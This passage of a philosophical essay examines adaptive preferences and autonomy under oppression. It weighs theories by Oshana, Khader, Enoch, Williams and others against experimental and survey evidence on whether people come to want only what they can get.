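Oshana's theory is the only one here on which the wife could become autonomous without changing how she thinks. Oshana also holds, surprisingly, that Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer who won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights, lacked autonomy because the state took away her post as a judge and many of her political rights. In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Benson objects that we can say what Iran did wrong without denying that Ebadi acted autonomously. He thinks Oshana uses autonomy to explain everything that is bad about oppression, when injustice and lost freedom can explain much of it. He seems right about Ebadi, since it is hard to see her defiance as anything but her own choice.

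### Women who know the price

The philosopher Uma Narayan thinks that Western feminists tend to imagine women elsewhere either as captives under patriarchy, held against their will, or as so completely deceived that they agree with all of it. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) tests both pictures against what the Pirzadi women of Delhi say about veiling. These women, whose families look after the shrine of the Sufi saint Nizamuddin Auliya, live largely in seclusion and wear the burqa when they go out.

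The women say the burqa makes them giddy in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. Some joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their schooling and movements, and they call themselves "frogs in a well". They also know that veiling shows modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women, and many would feel uncomfortable without it. A woman in a hurry can put a burqa on over her old housework clothes. She can also tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar and slip off to the cinema with a friend, and he won't recognise her if he passes her in the street.

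Narayan describes such a woman as choosing a bundle of things, some of which she wants and some of which she dislikes, without the power to separate them. In Enoch's terms, she consents to veiling with respectability rather than to going unveiled without it. Narayan also suggests that people may see oppression more clearly when it is blatant. If so, Benson's student, whom nobody has ever ordered to straighten her hair, is more likely to miss her own oppression than the women in burqas are to miss theirs.

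The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti had already named such arrangements "patriarchal bargains". *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988) argues that women work out strategies within the rules of their society, and that different rules produce different strategies. When an irrigation scheme in Gambia gave land and credit only to men, their wives refused to work the new rice fields for nothing. Because the women had always grown rice of their own, their husbands had to pay them wages or lend them a plot. In much of North Africa, the Middle East and Asia, a bride traditionally joined her husband's family with no property and came under his mother's authority. Women there received protection in exchange for submissiveness and propriety, and they often defended this bargain.

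They had a reason to, because a bride who raised sons would one day have authority over their wives. Suppose that each of her first twenty years in the household is worth nothing to her, and each of the next twenty, when she is the mother-in-law, is worth 5. In a household of equals every year would be worth 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how a clear-sighted woman might oppose a change that she would once have welcomed:

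| | Unequal household | Equal household |
|---|---|---|
| First twenty years | 0 | 60 |
| Next twenty years | 100 | 60 |
| Whole forty years | 100 | 120 |

At the start she would choose equality. Halfway through, she has already made the sacrifices that earn her authority, and a reform would leave her 40 worse off. Kandiyoti cites evidence from the anthropologist Margery Wolf that this loss can be terrible. Wolf found that suicide in China had been most common among young women, especially new brides, but that from the 1930s it rose sharply among women over 45. She connected this with sons' new freedom to choose their own wives, which took away older women's power.

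Women who bargain may still come to believe in the rules. Kandiyoti says that the prospect of inheriting authority encourages women to internalise the system thoroughly, and that the bargains shape unconscious parts of their identity as well as their rational choices. A bride may submit at first because she benefits, and forty years later be teaching her daughter-in-law that a good wife submits. Bargaining also doesn't explain the wife in Hill's example, since he stipulated that she was not trading anything. Hill invented her to test a theory, but an outsider who noticed only the veils of the real Pirzadi women could easily have thought they were like her.

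### Khader's case against demanding definitions

Narayan argues for a thin idea of autonomy, at least for deciding when a state may use force. She counts a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is literally coercing her. This holds even if strong social pressure leaves only one option she finds morally acceptable. Narayan worries that a more demanding definition would imply that other people's choices don't deserve respect.

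Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, develops this worry into a full argument against any theory that, like Oshana's, makes decent social conditions part of what autonomy *is*. She asks what happens when people in an unjust world use this concept of autonomy. She does not object to the claim that bad conditions can damage people's ability to reflect, which procedural theorists also accept.

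One use of autonomy is as an ideal of character. Khader describes Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, watches her figure, dresses expensively and takes care never to seem aggressive. This gets her better cases and promotions, but it also helps sustain the expectation that women like her should do it. If autonomy means taking the opportunities that lead to success in her society, Lydia should go on complying. If it means living as an equal, she should behave as though she already were one, which will harm her career. Khader thinks it perverse for feminists to recommend either course. A defender of Oshana could reply that her theory describes what Lydia lacks and isn't a guide to what she should do. Khader accepts that some theories of this kind don't guide action, but says that they are then no use as ideals.

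Khader's argument about paternalism is stronger. The usual reason not to override people's choices for their own good is respect for their autonomy. If autonomy includes good social conditions, then oppressed people have less of it by definition, and the people who dominate them have more. Oppressed people then seem to have a weaker claim to run their own lives, and force might even count as *increasing* their autonomy. Clare Chambers has argued for banning breast implants, because a ban may be the best way to free women from the expectation to have large breasts. On a theory like Oshana's, a ban gives a woman who badly wants implants a new opportunity, which can appear to make up for what she loses. Khader thinks this hides a real loss. If Lydia has come to enjoy the way she dresses, a rule against it takes away something she cares about, whatever it does for other women.

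Overruling people can also do harm that outsiders don't foresee. The Pirzadi women know that closing the shrine to free them from the veil would make them poorer, because they depend partly on its income, which depends on their visible purity.

Oshana answers that social conditions, not concepts, diminish people's autonomy. Stoljar says that her later theory, which requires the freedom to act against oppressive norms, calls for giving women options, not forcing them to use those options. Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions: having real opportunities, having the skills to govern oneself, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. A person can then lack opportunities without anyone doubting her skills. Khader replies that if self-government and opportunity are parts of the same good, Mackenzie still has to explain why self-government should outweigh opportunity when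 the two conflict. Khader prefers to say only that oppressed people lack opportunities, which is already a serious complaint.

"Autonomy" is partly a technical term, so philosophers have some freedom to choose a definition by its effects, strange as that may seem. Oshana also loses little by giving way, since she can still say, without calling the woman under the Taliban nonautonomous, that the woman has no income, no custody and no right to travel. The argument does much less to settle Hill's example of the wife. If something is wrong with her consent, the problem may be how she sees herself rather than a lack of opportunity.

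Khader also relies on an inference that people need not make. Enoch, for one, denies that a defect in someone's consent is by itself a reason to interfere. Khader can answer that people do make the inference, and she quotes the editors of a collection on autonomy, who report that some readers of relational theories conclude that women's "bad" choices deserve no respect. Oddly, Stoljar's test is less open than Oshana's to the charge of inequality, because if the domineering husband is no more autonomous than his wife, he can hardly claim that his autonomy entitles him to decide for her.

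### What each side gives up

Suppose Hill's deferential wife agrees to the move after careful thought. A procedural theorist has to accept her agreement as autonomous, even if she gave it because she has learned that her own wishes hardly count. The theorist can still say that the wife is badly off, or that a decent husband would not accept such an offer. But the theorist can't say that anything is wrong with the agreement itself, and many feminists think there is something wrong with it.

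A substantive theorist can call the wife's deference unfree, but only by building a value into the definition of a free choice. Few readers will object to the value in this case, which is that a wife's wishes matter as much as her husband's. But the definition can't persuade those who do object. A man who believes that wives should defer is unlikely to change his mind on hearing that deference is unfree, if "unfree" already means, in part, that it violates equality. Critics also complain that such theories confuse ruling oneself with ruling oneself *correctly*. And some other cases require more contentious values. A theorist who says that the Pirzadi women do not veil autonomously needs a view about modesty and religion that many thoughtful people reject.

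Westlund's test works rather well here. The wife probably fails it, and the Pirzadi women, who can explain both what they dislike about veiling and why they do it, probably pass. Applying the test doesn't require deciding whether veiling is bad. But the fundamentalist woman who argues fluently for her own inferiority also passes. Anyone who thinks her consent is defective too will have to base that judgment at least partly on the content of her beliefs.

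Some cases are hard for both procedural and substantive theories of autonomy to explain. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, discusses a Duke University student who appeared in violent and degrading pornography in 2014 and told an interviewer that the work had restored her agency. A procedural theorist will struggle to find a fault in her choice, since she gave her reasons clearly and nobody seems to have coerced her. A substantive theorist looks for an oppressive value that she has absorbed, but the values she named were strength, control and independence. Martin suggests that people find out what they want partly by acting on it, and that they can only act in ways that make sense in their culture. A man may struggle to value being a stay-at-home father where people take the phrase to mean unemployed. Similarly, a young woman who wants to be independent may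 find that a way to show it in her culture is submissive.

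## Do people really come to want what they can get?

Aesop's fox and Hill's deferential wife are fictional, so they aren't evidence of how often real people come to want only what they can have. An ideal experiment would put something out of reach for randomly chosen people, check whether they came to value it less, and then offer it to them again. Psychologists have done roughly this with test scores and snacks. Nobody could run such an experiment on people's childhoods, so the evidence about poverty and oppression comes mainly from surveys and from reforms that reached some places and not others.

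### Bad marks and unreachable snacks

*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports the experiments closest to the fable, six studies with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of the studies, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and then received made-up results, which placed half of them in the bottom 20% and the other half in the top 20% (Scientific American, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*). Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how good it would feel to finish in the top 10% on the real test. People given bad practice results predicted less happiness. The researchers then gave everyone a top score, and the two groups were equally happy about it.

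The people who had failed were belittling something they would enjoy. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go, until they did well on it. The main exception was people who cared a great deal about achievement, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

This is good evidence of something like sour grapes, but the change was in people's forecasts of their feelings, and a single success was enough to correct them. Elster expected adaptation to be reversible, though he probably had longer-lasting changes in mind.

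The effect may also depend on wounded pride. In *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked 350 people in China to guess things like the weight of a whale, and presented this as a fun quiz. People who did well on one part and badly on another expected *more* happiness from a future success in the part they had failed. In a second study, they told some of the 407 participants that the test measured intelligence and predicted success in life. Within that group, failure lowered the happiness people expected from doing well later. If protecting one's self-image drives the effect, it may not extend to many of the cases that worry philosophers, such as that of a girl whose village has no secondary school, because she hasn't failed at anything.

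Physical obstacles can also lower the value people place on things. Gross, Woelbert and Strobel (2015), in *The Fox and the Grapes*, found that people would pay less for snacks while wearing heavy wristbands, even though they didn't have to reach for the snacks. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2019), in *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, ran a test closer to the fable. They had 66 hungry people rate foods, decide whether to squeeze a handgrip to win each one, and then rate the foods again. Some foods required a stronger squeeze than the person could manage. People rated foods higher after deciding to try for them, and higher still after winning them. But the effects were small, at 0.09 for deciding and 0.04 for winning, where 1 is the typical spread of a person's ratings. The changes carried over into later decisions about which foods to try for, so people weren't merely saying they liked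 the foods they had won.

### Choosing between two art prints

Much older research concerns options that people turn down. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm. In a common version, people rank fifteen art prints, choose between the ones they ranked 7th and 9th, and then rank all fifteen again. On average, the chosen print moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists call the sum of these two movements the spread, and for fifty years they took it as proof that choosing changes what people like. They usually explained the change as dissonance reduction, which Elster had compared to sour grapes.

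Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the spread would appear even if nobody's tastes changed. People rank fifteen prints rather roughly, and their choice then gives a second clue to what they liked all along. Suppose that three-quarters of participants really place the "7th" print four places above the "9th", and the other quarter really place it four places below. On average it is two places above, just as in the first ranking. Now suppose that everyone chooses the print they really prefer, and that their second ranking is accurate:

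| | Share of people | Chosen print's lead, first ranking | Chosen print's lead, second ranking | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the 7th print | 75% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Choose the 9th print | 25% | −2 | 4 | 6 |

The average spread is 3 places, although no one has changed their mind about anything.

Chen and Risen then tested this on people. In their first study, 80 students ranked the prints twice. Half made the critical choice after the first ranking but before the second, and the rest made it after both. The spread was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, which was not a significant difference. Rationalisation could not have caused the second group's spread, because they had not yet made the choice when they ranked the prints. In a second study, 100 students chose between prints knowing that they would get the one they picked. The spread was 1.94 when the choice came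 before the second ranking and 0.94 when it came after, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. Researchers had used the old method to argue that monkeys, young children and people with amnesia rationalise their choices, and Chen and Risen considered those conclusions premature.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi's reply, *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that the mathematical proof behind the criticism was incorrect as stated, though it could be repaired for a particular case. But the practical advice was sound, and other researchers started to use control groups like the one in these two studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence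 interval 0.32 to 0.49). An effect of that size would put the average person in one group above about 66% of the people in the other. The researchers found no sign that journals had inflated the figure by publishing only successful studies.

Choosing probably does change what people like by a modest amount, though perhaps only when the choice is difficult. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, offered people a lottery for real money alongside another that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that chance decided whether they took the first lottery. Later they offered the original lottery against a new one with different strengths. People picked the original about equally often whether they had previously taken or rejected it. But the first choice had involved no trade-off, so people had little to regret or rationalise.

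The evidence for dissonance, the theory that is supposed to explain these effects, is weaker. In another classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who feel they chose to write it will change their opinion more than those who had to, because they can't blame anybody else. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 people and found no significant difference between the two groups. The original study had reported an enormous effect with ten people in each group. In the replication, people who argued against their own view did end up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote about something neutral, so the essays had some effect, but apparently not because people felt they had chosen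 to write them. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* suggests that the laboratory settings, or changes in people since the 1980s, may explain the failure to replicate. The replication team replied in *When replication fails* (2024) that many studies of dissonance have been too small to rely on.

Even if dissonance theory is right, the fox had no decision to justify, unlike someone who rejects a print. The free-choice experiments make it more plausible that people adjust their wants without noticing, but they don't show that a lack of options makes people do it.

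### Bans and presidents

People also warm to things they had no say in. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed Americans shortly before the 2000 presidential election and gave them different reports of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more desirable the more likely his victory seemed, even if he belonged to the other party. People with no party, who presumably had less at stake, did not. In a second study, students judged a rise in tuition fees more favourably when it seemed more likely.

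*Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), by the psychologist Kristin Laurin, reports surveys of San Franciscans around the start of a ban on selling plastic water bottles, people in Ontario around the start of a smoking ban, and Americans around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. All three groups viewed the expected change more favorably in the days just after it happened than in the days just before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin thinks people start finding ways to feel better about an outcome as soon as it becomes real.

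These studies resemble real politics more closely than the art prints do. People had known for some time that each change was coming, and they could learn little about a presidency in a few days, so new information is unlikely to explain all of the results. But average approval can rise entirely because opponents dislike a measure slightly less than they did. Nor does a rise show that the measure was good. If Ontario had repealed its smoking ban, the same process would presumably have helped people accept the repeal.

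### Satisfaction under hardship

People with serious disabilities often say their lives are going much better than outsiders would guess. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named this pattern in *The Disability Paradox* (1999). They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54% of those with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Barnes, who thinks outsiders are wrong to assume that disability makes a life worse, would not find this paradoxical.

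Panel studies can show whether people have adapted because they question the same people year after year, whereas a single interview can't show what someone would have said before. The psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British panels in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007). He found that people's life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations when they became disabled, and recovered little in the following years. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used the British data and estimated a larger recovery, of about 30% of the loss if the disability was severe and about 50% if it was moderate. Both results are compatible with the interviews, since people can be fairly content and still be less content than they were.

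People seem to adapt even less to poverty. In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), the economists Andrew Clark, Conchita d'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi followed almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It then stayed low for as long as the poverty lasted. The economists looked for a cause of becoming poor that might explain why people did not adapt, but found none.

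This is a problem for the view that poor people generally learn to be content, but less of a problem for Sen, whose examples are mostly people who have never known anything better. Germans who lose their jobs remember having money and can see neighbours who still have it. International surveys suggest, though, that people who have always been poor aren't especially content either. In *Income, Health, and Well-Being Around the World* (2008), the economist Angus Deaton found that average life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries than in poor ones. If deprivation reliably produced contentment, the gap should have been small. Poor people on the whole tell interviewers that their lives are going badly, even if Sen's widows under-reported their illnesses.

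None of these surveys measures a preference directly. Suppose a man rates his life at 8 out of 10, loses the use of his legs, drops to 4, and is back at 7 five years later. His mood may have recovered while his preference has not changed, as with the colostomy patients Enoch mentions. He may also have started to use the scale differently, so that 7 now means "good for someone in my position". His preference has adapted only if he no longer prefers to be able to walk, and this is because he can't. His rating would be the same in all three cases, because rating his satisfaction doesn't require him to compare life with and without the use of his legs.

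Some health researchers do ask for such comparisons. They might ask a patient how many of their remaining years they would give up to live the rest without their condition. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues found that patients with a colostomy would give up less time to be rid of it than former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. Both groups knew the condition from experience. The current patients may have come to mind it less because they were stuck with it, but the researchers suspected that the former patients remembered it as worse than it was.

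Low satisfaction does not prove that preferences are intact either. Benson's student has thoroughly absorbed the norm about her looks, and it makes her miserable. But the process that Elster described exists to relieve frustration. If people have been poor for years and feel no better, that process either has not occurred or has had little effect.

### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

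The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji took up Marx's problem in *The Role of Stereotyping in System-Justification and the Production of False Consciousness* (1994). They observed that people are motivated to think well of themselves and of their own group, and proposed a further motive to see the existing social order as fair and natural. All three motives lead a rich man to the same beliefs, but a poor woman who believes that people get what they deserve preserves her faith in the system while thinking less of herself and people like her.

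In 2003 Jost and several colleagues went further, arguing that disadvantaged people might defend the system more strongly than anybody else. If believing in the system harms them more, it should also cause them more dissonance, which they might reduce by defending it. In some American surveys they found that poorer people were more likely than richer people to say, for example, that large differences in pay are necessary to make people work hard. If this finding were general, it would mean that oppression tends to make the oppressed support the system.

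The tendency to want what one can get does not seem to be general. In *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* (2013), Mark Brandt used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 people in total, to compare trust in government and other institutions by income, education, class, race and gender. In most analyses, the disadvantaged trusted these institutions less than other people did, or about as much. Neither greater inequality nor differences in civil liberties reliably led the disadvantaged to trust them more than others did.

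Trusting the courts may not mean thinking society is fair. Brandt and many colleagues later asked about fairness more directly in *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy Across Countries* (2020). Among 12,788 people in 30 countries, those who placed themselves higher on the social ladder thought the system more legitimate. The researchers tested eight factors that might reverse this pattern, including belief in social mobility. Some weakened it, but none reversed it. The results fit Abercrombie, Hill and Turner's view that a society's ruling ideas are held mainly by its ruling class.

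If 60% of rich people and 45% of poor people think that society is fair, the bolder prediction is wrong, but the weaker claim still holds, because many poor people have an opinion that needs explaining. They might hold it because they are motivated to justify the system, or for ordinary reasons such as pride in their country, a rising wage, or the hope that their children will do better. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears have argued that people's attachment to their groups can account for most of the evidence without a separate motive to justify the system. It is hard to tell from a survey of attitudes which explanation is right, and some respondents may be giving the answer that seems safest.

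### What changes when conditions do

If people have adapted to having few options, giving them more, or showing them that more are possible, should change what they want. India provided an unusually good test of this because a 1993 law reserved a share of village council leaderships for women, and officials in West Bengal chose the villages at random. Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo, Rohini Pande and Petia Topalova collected 8,453 surveys from adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages for *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012).

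In villages where the post of leader had never been reserved for a woman, parents had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters, and boys had higher ambitions than girls. In villages with a woman leader for two election cycles, the gap was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gap in schooling between boys and girls had disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework. The economists found no sign that young women's job prospects had improved, so they think the leaders mattered mainly as role models.

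This is probably the best evidence that many people want less because better options seem closed to them. The girls' job prospects had not improved, but more of them wanted a career or a longer education. Ten years of women leaders closed about a third of the gap among adolescents, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the effect. The other two-thirds could reflect deeper adaptation, a realistic view of the obstacles that remained, or wants that girls would have had anyway.

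However, the study can't show what happened in the girls' minds. One girl may have given up on an ambition and taken it up again. Another may always have wanted to study and only now thought it worth saying so, and a third may have picked up a new ambition from someone she admired. Only the first would have had an adaptive preference of the kind Elster described. *Powerful Women: Does Exposure Reduce Bias?* (2009), an earlier study of the same reform, found a similar distinction between beliefs and tastes among male villagers. After living under a woman leader, the men no longer underrated how well women governed, but they disliked the idea of being governed by one as much as before.

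Argument can also change attitudes without any change in people's options. In *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (2022), Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran evaluated a two-year programme in which government schools in the Indian state of Haryana held classroom discussions about gender. They randomly chose which of 314 schools took part. The programme raised pupils' support for gender equality by 0.18 standard deviations, which the economists describe as converting 16% of regressive attitudes. Most of this effect remained two years after the classes ended. Boys in particular reported doing more of the housework.

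The programme did not noticeably raise girls' own aspirations, perhaps because these were already high. So a girl could think that women should stay at home and still want to go to college, or learn to reject that norm without wanting anything new for herself. In Haryana, the norms girls accepted and the lives they wanted were linked less closely than theories of internalised oppression tend to assume.

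Other experiments test the Marxist idea that people support unequal arrangements because they have the facts wrong. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), showed thousands of Americans how unequal incomes had become and where their own income ranked. Many more of them then called inequality a serious problem, but their views on taxes and benefits hardly changed, except that support for the estate tax doubled once they learned how few families pay it. In *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso gave people in the United States and four European countries pessimistic information about a poor child's chances of getting rich. Left-wing and right-wing participants both became more pessimistic, but only the left-wing participants became keener on redistribution.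 Right-wing participants did not want the government to do more, since they tended to see it as part of the problem.

In Buenos Aires, Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz found that many poor people thought they were closer to the middle of the income distribution than they were. Those who learned the truth asked for more redistribution, so correcting a mistake about means, in Leiter's sense, was enough to change their view. But the American results suggest that such mistakes explain only part of poor people's support for low taxes. A voter who distrusts the government may learn exactly how unequal the country is and still doubt that the government would spend extra tax money well.

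### How much adaptation could explain

No study has counted what share of poor or oppressed people's preferences are adaptive, and it would be hard to design one that did. But the size of the measured effects gives some idea of where adaptation is a likely explanation. Suppose that people differ in how strongly they prefer a better option to a worse one, and that losing the better option lowers everyone's relative liking for it by 0.4 standard deviations. That is borrowed from the free-choice experiments as a plausible size, although those experiments measured something a little different. If people's preferences follow the usual bell curve, the results depend heavily on how far apart the options were to begin with:

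| Average lead of the better option | Prefer it before adapting | Prefer it after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 34% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 73% |
| 2 standard deviations | 98% | 95% |

Adaptation of this size changes the minds of about one person in six when people are evenly divided, but about one in thirty when nearly everyone prefers one option. So it could easily explain why someone who failed at music now prefers philosophy, but it poorly explains why a woman would rather be hungry than well fed. This supports Khader's advice to look first for an obstacle or a competing need.

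These effects come from hour-long laboratory experiments, but a woman may live under the same rule for forty years. Over that time, repeated small changes could add up to a large one, or they could fade or reach a limit, as Germans' lasting unhappiness with poverty suggests. The West Bengal study is more informative because it concerns real lives, and it suggests a substantial but far from total effect. Adaptation is most believable when people have hardly ever seen the alternative, as with girls who had never seen a woman run anything, and least believable when they can see what they are missing every day.

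## Can any test tell a shaped preference from an authentic one?

Surveys and experiments can show roughly how often people come to want what they can get, but they can't show whether a particular woman's preference is her own. Philosophers have proposed tests for that, and the hungry wife is a hard case for most of them. Suppose she and her husband have 4,500 calories of food a day. She needs 2,000 and he needs 2,500, so there is enough for both, but she eats 1,300 and gives him 3,200. She is not afraid of him, she is not trading food for something she wants more, and she would express the same preference in a secret ballot. She would turn down an equal household if offered one.

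She also endorses her preference at every level of reflection. She prefers to go short, she is glad to be a woman who prefers it, and she would think less of herself if she stopped being glad. Enoch calls this a deep oppression case. Few real women may fit this description exactly, since many who seem to fit it are making the best of bad options. A good test should still give the right answer about a woman who does.

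### Looking inside the person

The hungry wife passes Frankfurt's test of wholehearted identification, because no part of her objects. Enoch argues that her case refutes every theory that bases autonomy entirely on facts about the person's own mind. He includes Christman's theory, under which autonomy also depends on how she would feel about the history of her desire. Her complete approval may mean that she has thought freely and reached a settled view, or that her upbringing left nothing in her that could object.

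In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024), Pettigrew describes how a person's preferences about their own preferences can also adapt to restrictions. His example is a gay man in a religious community that abhors his sexuality, but the wife's case works in the same way. She comes to prefer small meals because only small meals are open to her. Her community also has no place for a wife who resents them, so she comes to prefer being a wife who doesn't, and the same happens at each higher level. Each level adapts to its own restriction, so her approval of the preference is not independent evidence in its favour.

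A defender of Frankfurt could accept the result, as procedural theorists may have to with Hill's deferential wife. Enoch finds that answer especially depressing because it would mark oppression's absolute victory, and he would accept it only if he had no other option. A depressing view can still be true, so the case against this one depends largely on whether one of the other tests works.

### Judging what she wants

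Suppose a devoted wife also eats 1,300 calories so that her husband can have 3,200, and is just as wholehearted about it. She does it purely out of love, in a society where wives don't normally do this and nobody expects it of them. Enoch uses a woman like her to argue that no preference is nonautonomous just because of what it is for. Her situation is hardly ideal, but it is difficult to see a failure of autonomy in it.

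Pettigrew makes a similar point with the Angel in the House, a character from Virginia Woolf's essay "Professions for Women". If there is chicken, she takes the leg, and if there is a draught, she sits in it. A man who acquired the same habits after a balanced upbringing in a fairly equal society would seem strange but almost admirable, and few people would doubt that he was acting autonomously.

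Someone who thinks content matters can reply that the two wives want different things. The devoted wife wants the man she loves to eat well, while the hungry wife wants husbands to eat before wives. Theories such as Stoljar's do consider a person's reasons in this way. But the reply doesn't answer another of Enoch's objections. Suppose someone secretly hypnotises the hungry wife into wanting her fair share of the food. Her new wish and the reasons she gives for it are sensible, yet the wish seems no more her own than the old one.

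This suggests looking at how the wish formed. Every wish has outside causes, so the hard part is saying which ones matter. A list meant to avoid moral judgements, with items such as coercion and manipulation, would not cover the hungry wife if nobody coerced or manipulated her. Her mother may have sincerely taught her what she had learned from her own mother. Enoch also doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without using moral ideas. Even if someone could, he would want to know what the items on the list have in common.

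### Telling her where the belief came from

Geuss's test, from *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), is whether the wife would keep her belief once she knew why she held it. According to the London Review of Books' *Hegel contra Sociology*, we can fault a belief because it doesn't match the world, because we would not accept its origins on reflection, or because we would disavow its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the second fault more exactly: a person holds a belief only because of certain social facts, those facts give her no reason to hold it, and knowing about them would undermine it.

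Suppose the hungry wife believes that men fall ill on less than 3,000 calories a day, then learns that the village elders made this up during a famine to keep more food for themselves. She would probably stop believing it, and she might start eating more. But if her wish rests on the idea that a good wife eats last, she may not be troubled to learn that she thinks so only because her mother and grandmother did. She may answer that they brought her up well. She then passes this test for the same reason that Benson's student passes Christman's.

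The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and other critical theorists set a higher standard by asking whether people could have arrived at a belief, or could keep it, if they could discuss it freely. The wife is less likely to pass this test, but since she has never taken part in such a discussion, somebody else has to work out what she would say in one. Their estimate will depend heavily on their own view of society, as Lukács's did when he imputed a consciousness to the working class.

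Critics may not need to know where a belief came from. When Marxists complain that a belief serves a class interest, Geuss thinks they are really objecting that it is false. In the London Review of Books' account of his argument, the belief is false because it presents one group's interest as everyone's. If the wife says that the whole family does best when the men eat first, a critic can point out that she belongs to the family and is malnourished.

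### Acceptance that power has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that a state must offer each of its subjects a justification of its power, because power does not justify itself. But people with power can drill others into accepting it. He therefore adopts what he calls the critical theory principle, that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance.

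The principle applies easily to a household. If the men who control the food also taught a hungry wife that they ought to control it, her agreement is no evidence that they are right. Elster similarly objected to citing the fox's indifference to the grapes as a reason for denying it the grapes.

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) discusses a fuller version of the test from Williams's book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Williams imagines disadvantaged people asking why they accept the system they live under. They accept it because their instructors said it was just, and they trust the instructors because the system gives the instructors authority. Unless they can assess the instructors independently, they are reasoning in a circle. The hungry wife might escape the circle by asking a nurse, or by noticing that she feels dizzy at work. Williams also limits the test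 to people who discover that someone's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim. A wife who had seen her husband collapse in the fields when he ate less would have another reason.

Williams concedes it is hard to decide when power has "produced" someone's acceptance. He thinks race and gender are easy cases, partly because the reasons given for disadvantaging people on these grounds are false or, by everyone's standards, irrelevant. The hungry wife would then be an easy case too. But this answer depends partly on judging the content of her belief, not only how she came to hold it. It is also unclear who coerced her if she learned the rule from a loving mother who went hungry herself.

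Aytac argues that Williams's principle identifies circular reasoning, which is not always a sign of domination. Some people accept a government's authority because its power over *other* people has become part of their own identity. That power explains their acceptance, but the government is not dominating them. Similarly, the hungry wife's husband may accept that men eat first only because he grew up under that rule, so his agreement is no better evidence for it than hers. But the rule keeps him well fed, so it would be strange to call him its victim. The principle can therefore be a reason to discount both spouses' agreement without settling whether either of them has a preference of their own.

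### The worth of the alternatives

In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo (2016) judges the options a person had rather than the one she came to prefer. *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, also by Terlazzo, explains that a preference counts as autonomous only if the person encountered "live and valuable" alternatives while developing it. Terlazzo can therefore allow that any preference might be autonomous, including a preference for going hungry.

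One valuable alternative for the hungry wife would be to eat properly in a household that still respected her. If she has only heard about such households on the radio, this is hardly a live option for her, so her preference is adaptive. The devoted wife had the option all along, so other people should defer to her choice. They should also defer to a woman who came to prefer eating last after living for years among wives who ate as much as their husbands and taking their way of life seriously. Elster's freedom condition is easier to meet. It requires only that a person be free to do otherwise, and even a wife whose one alternative is to beg in the street has that freedom.

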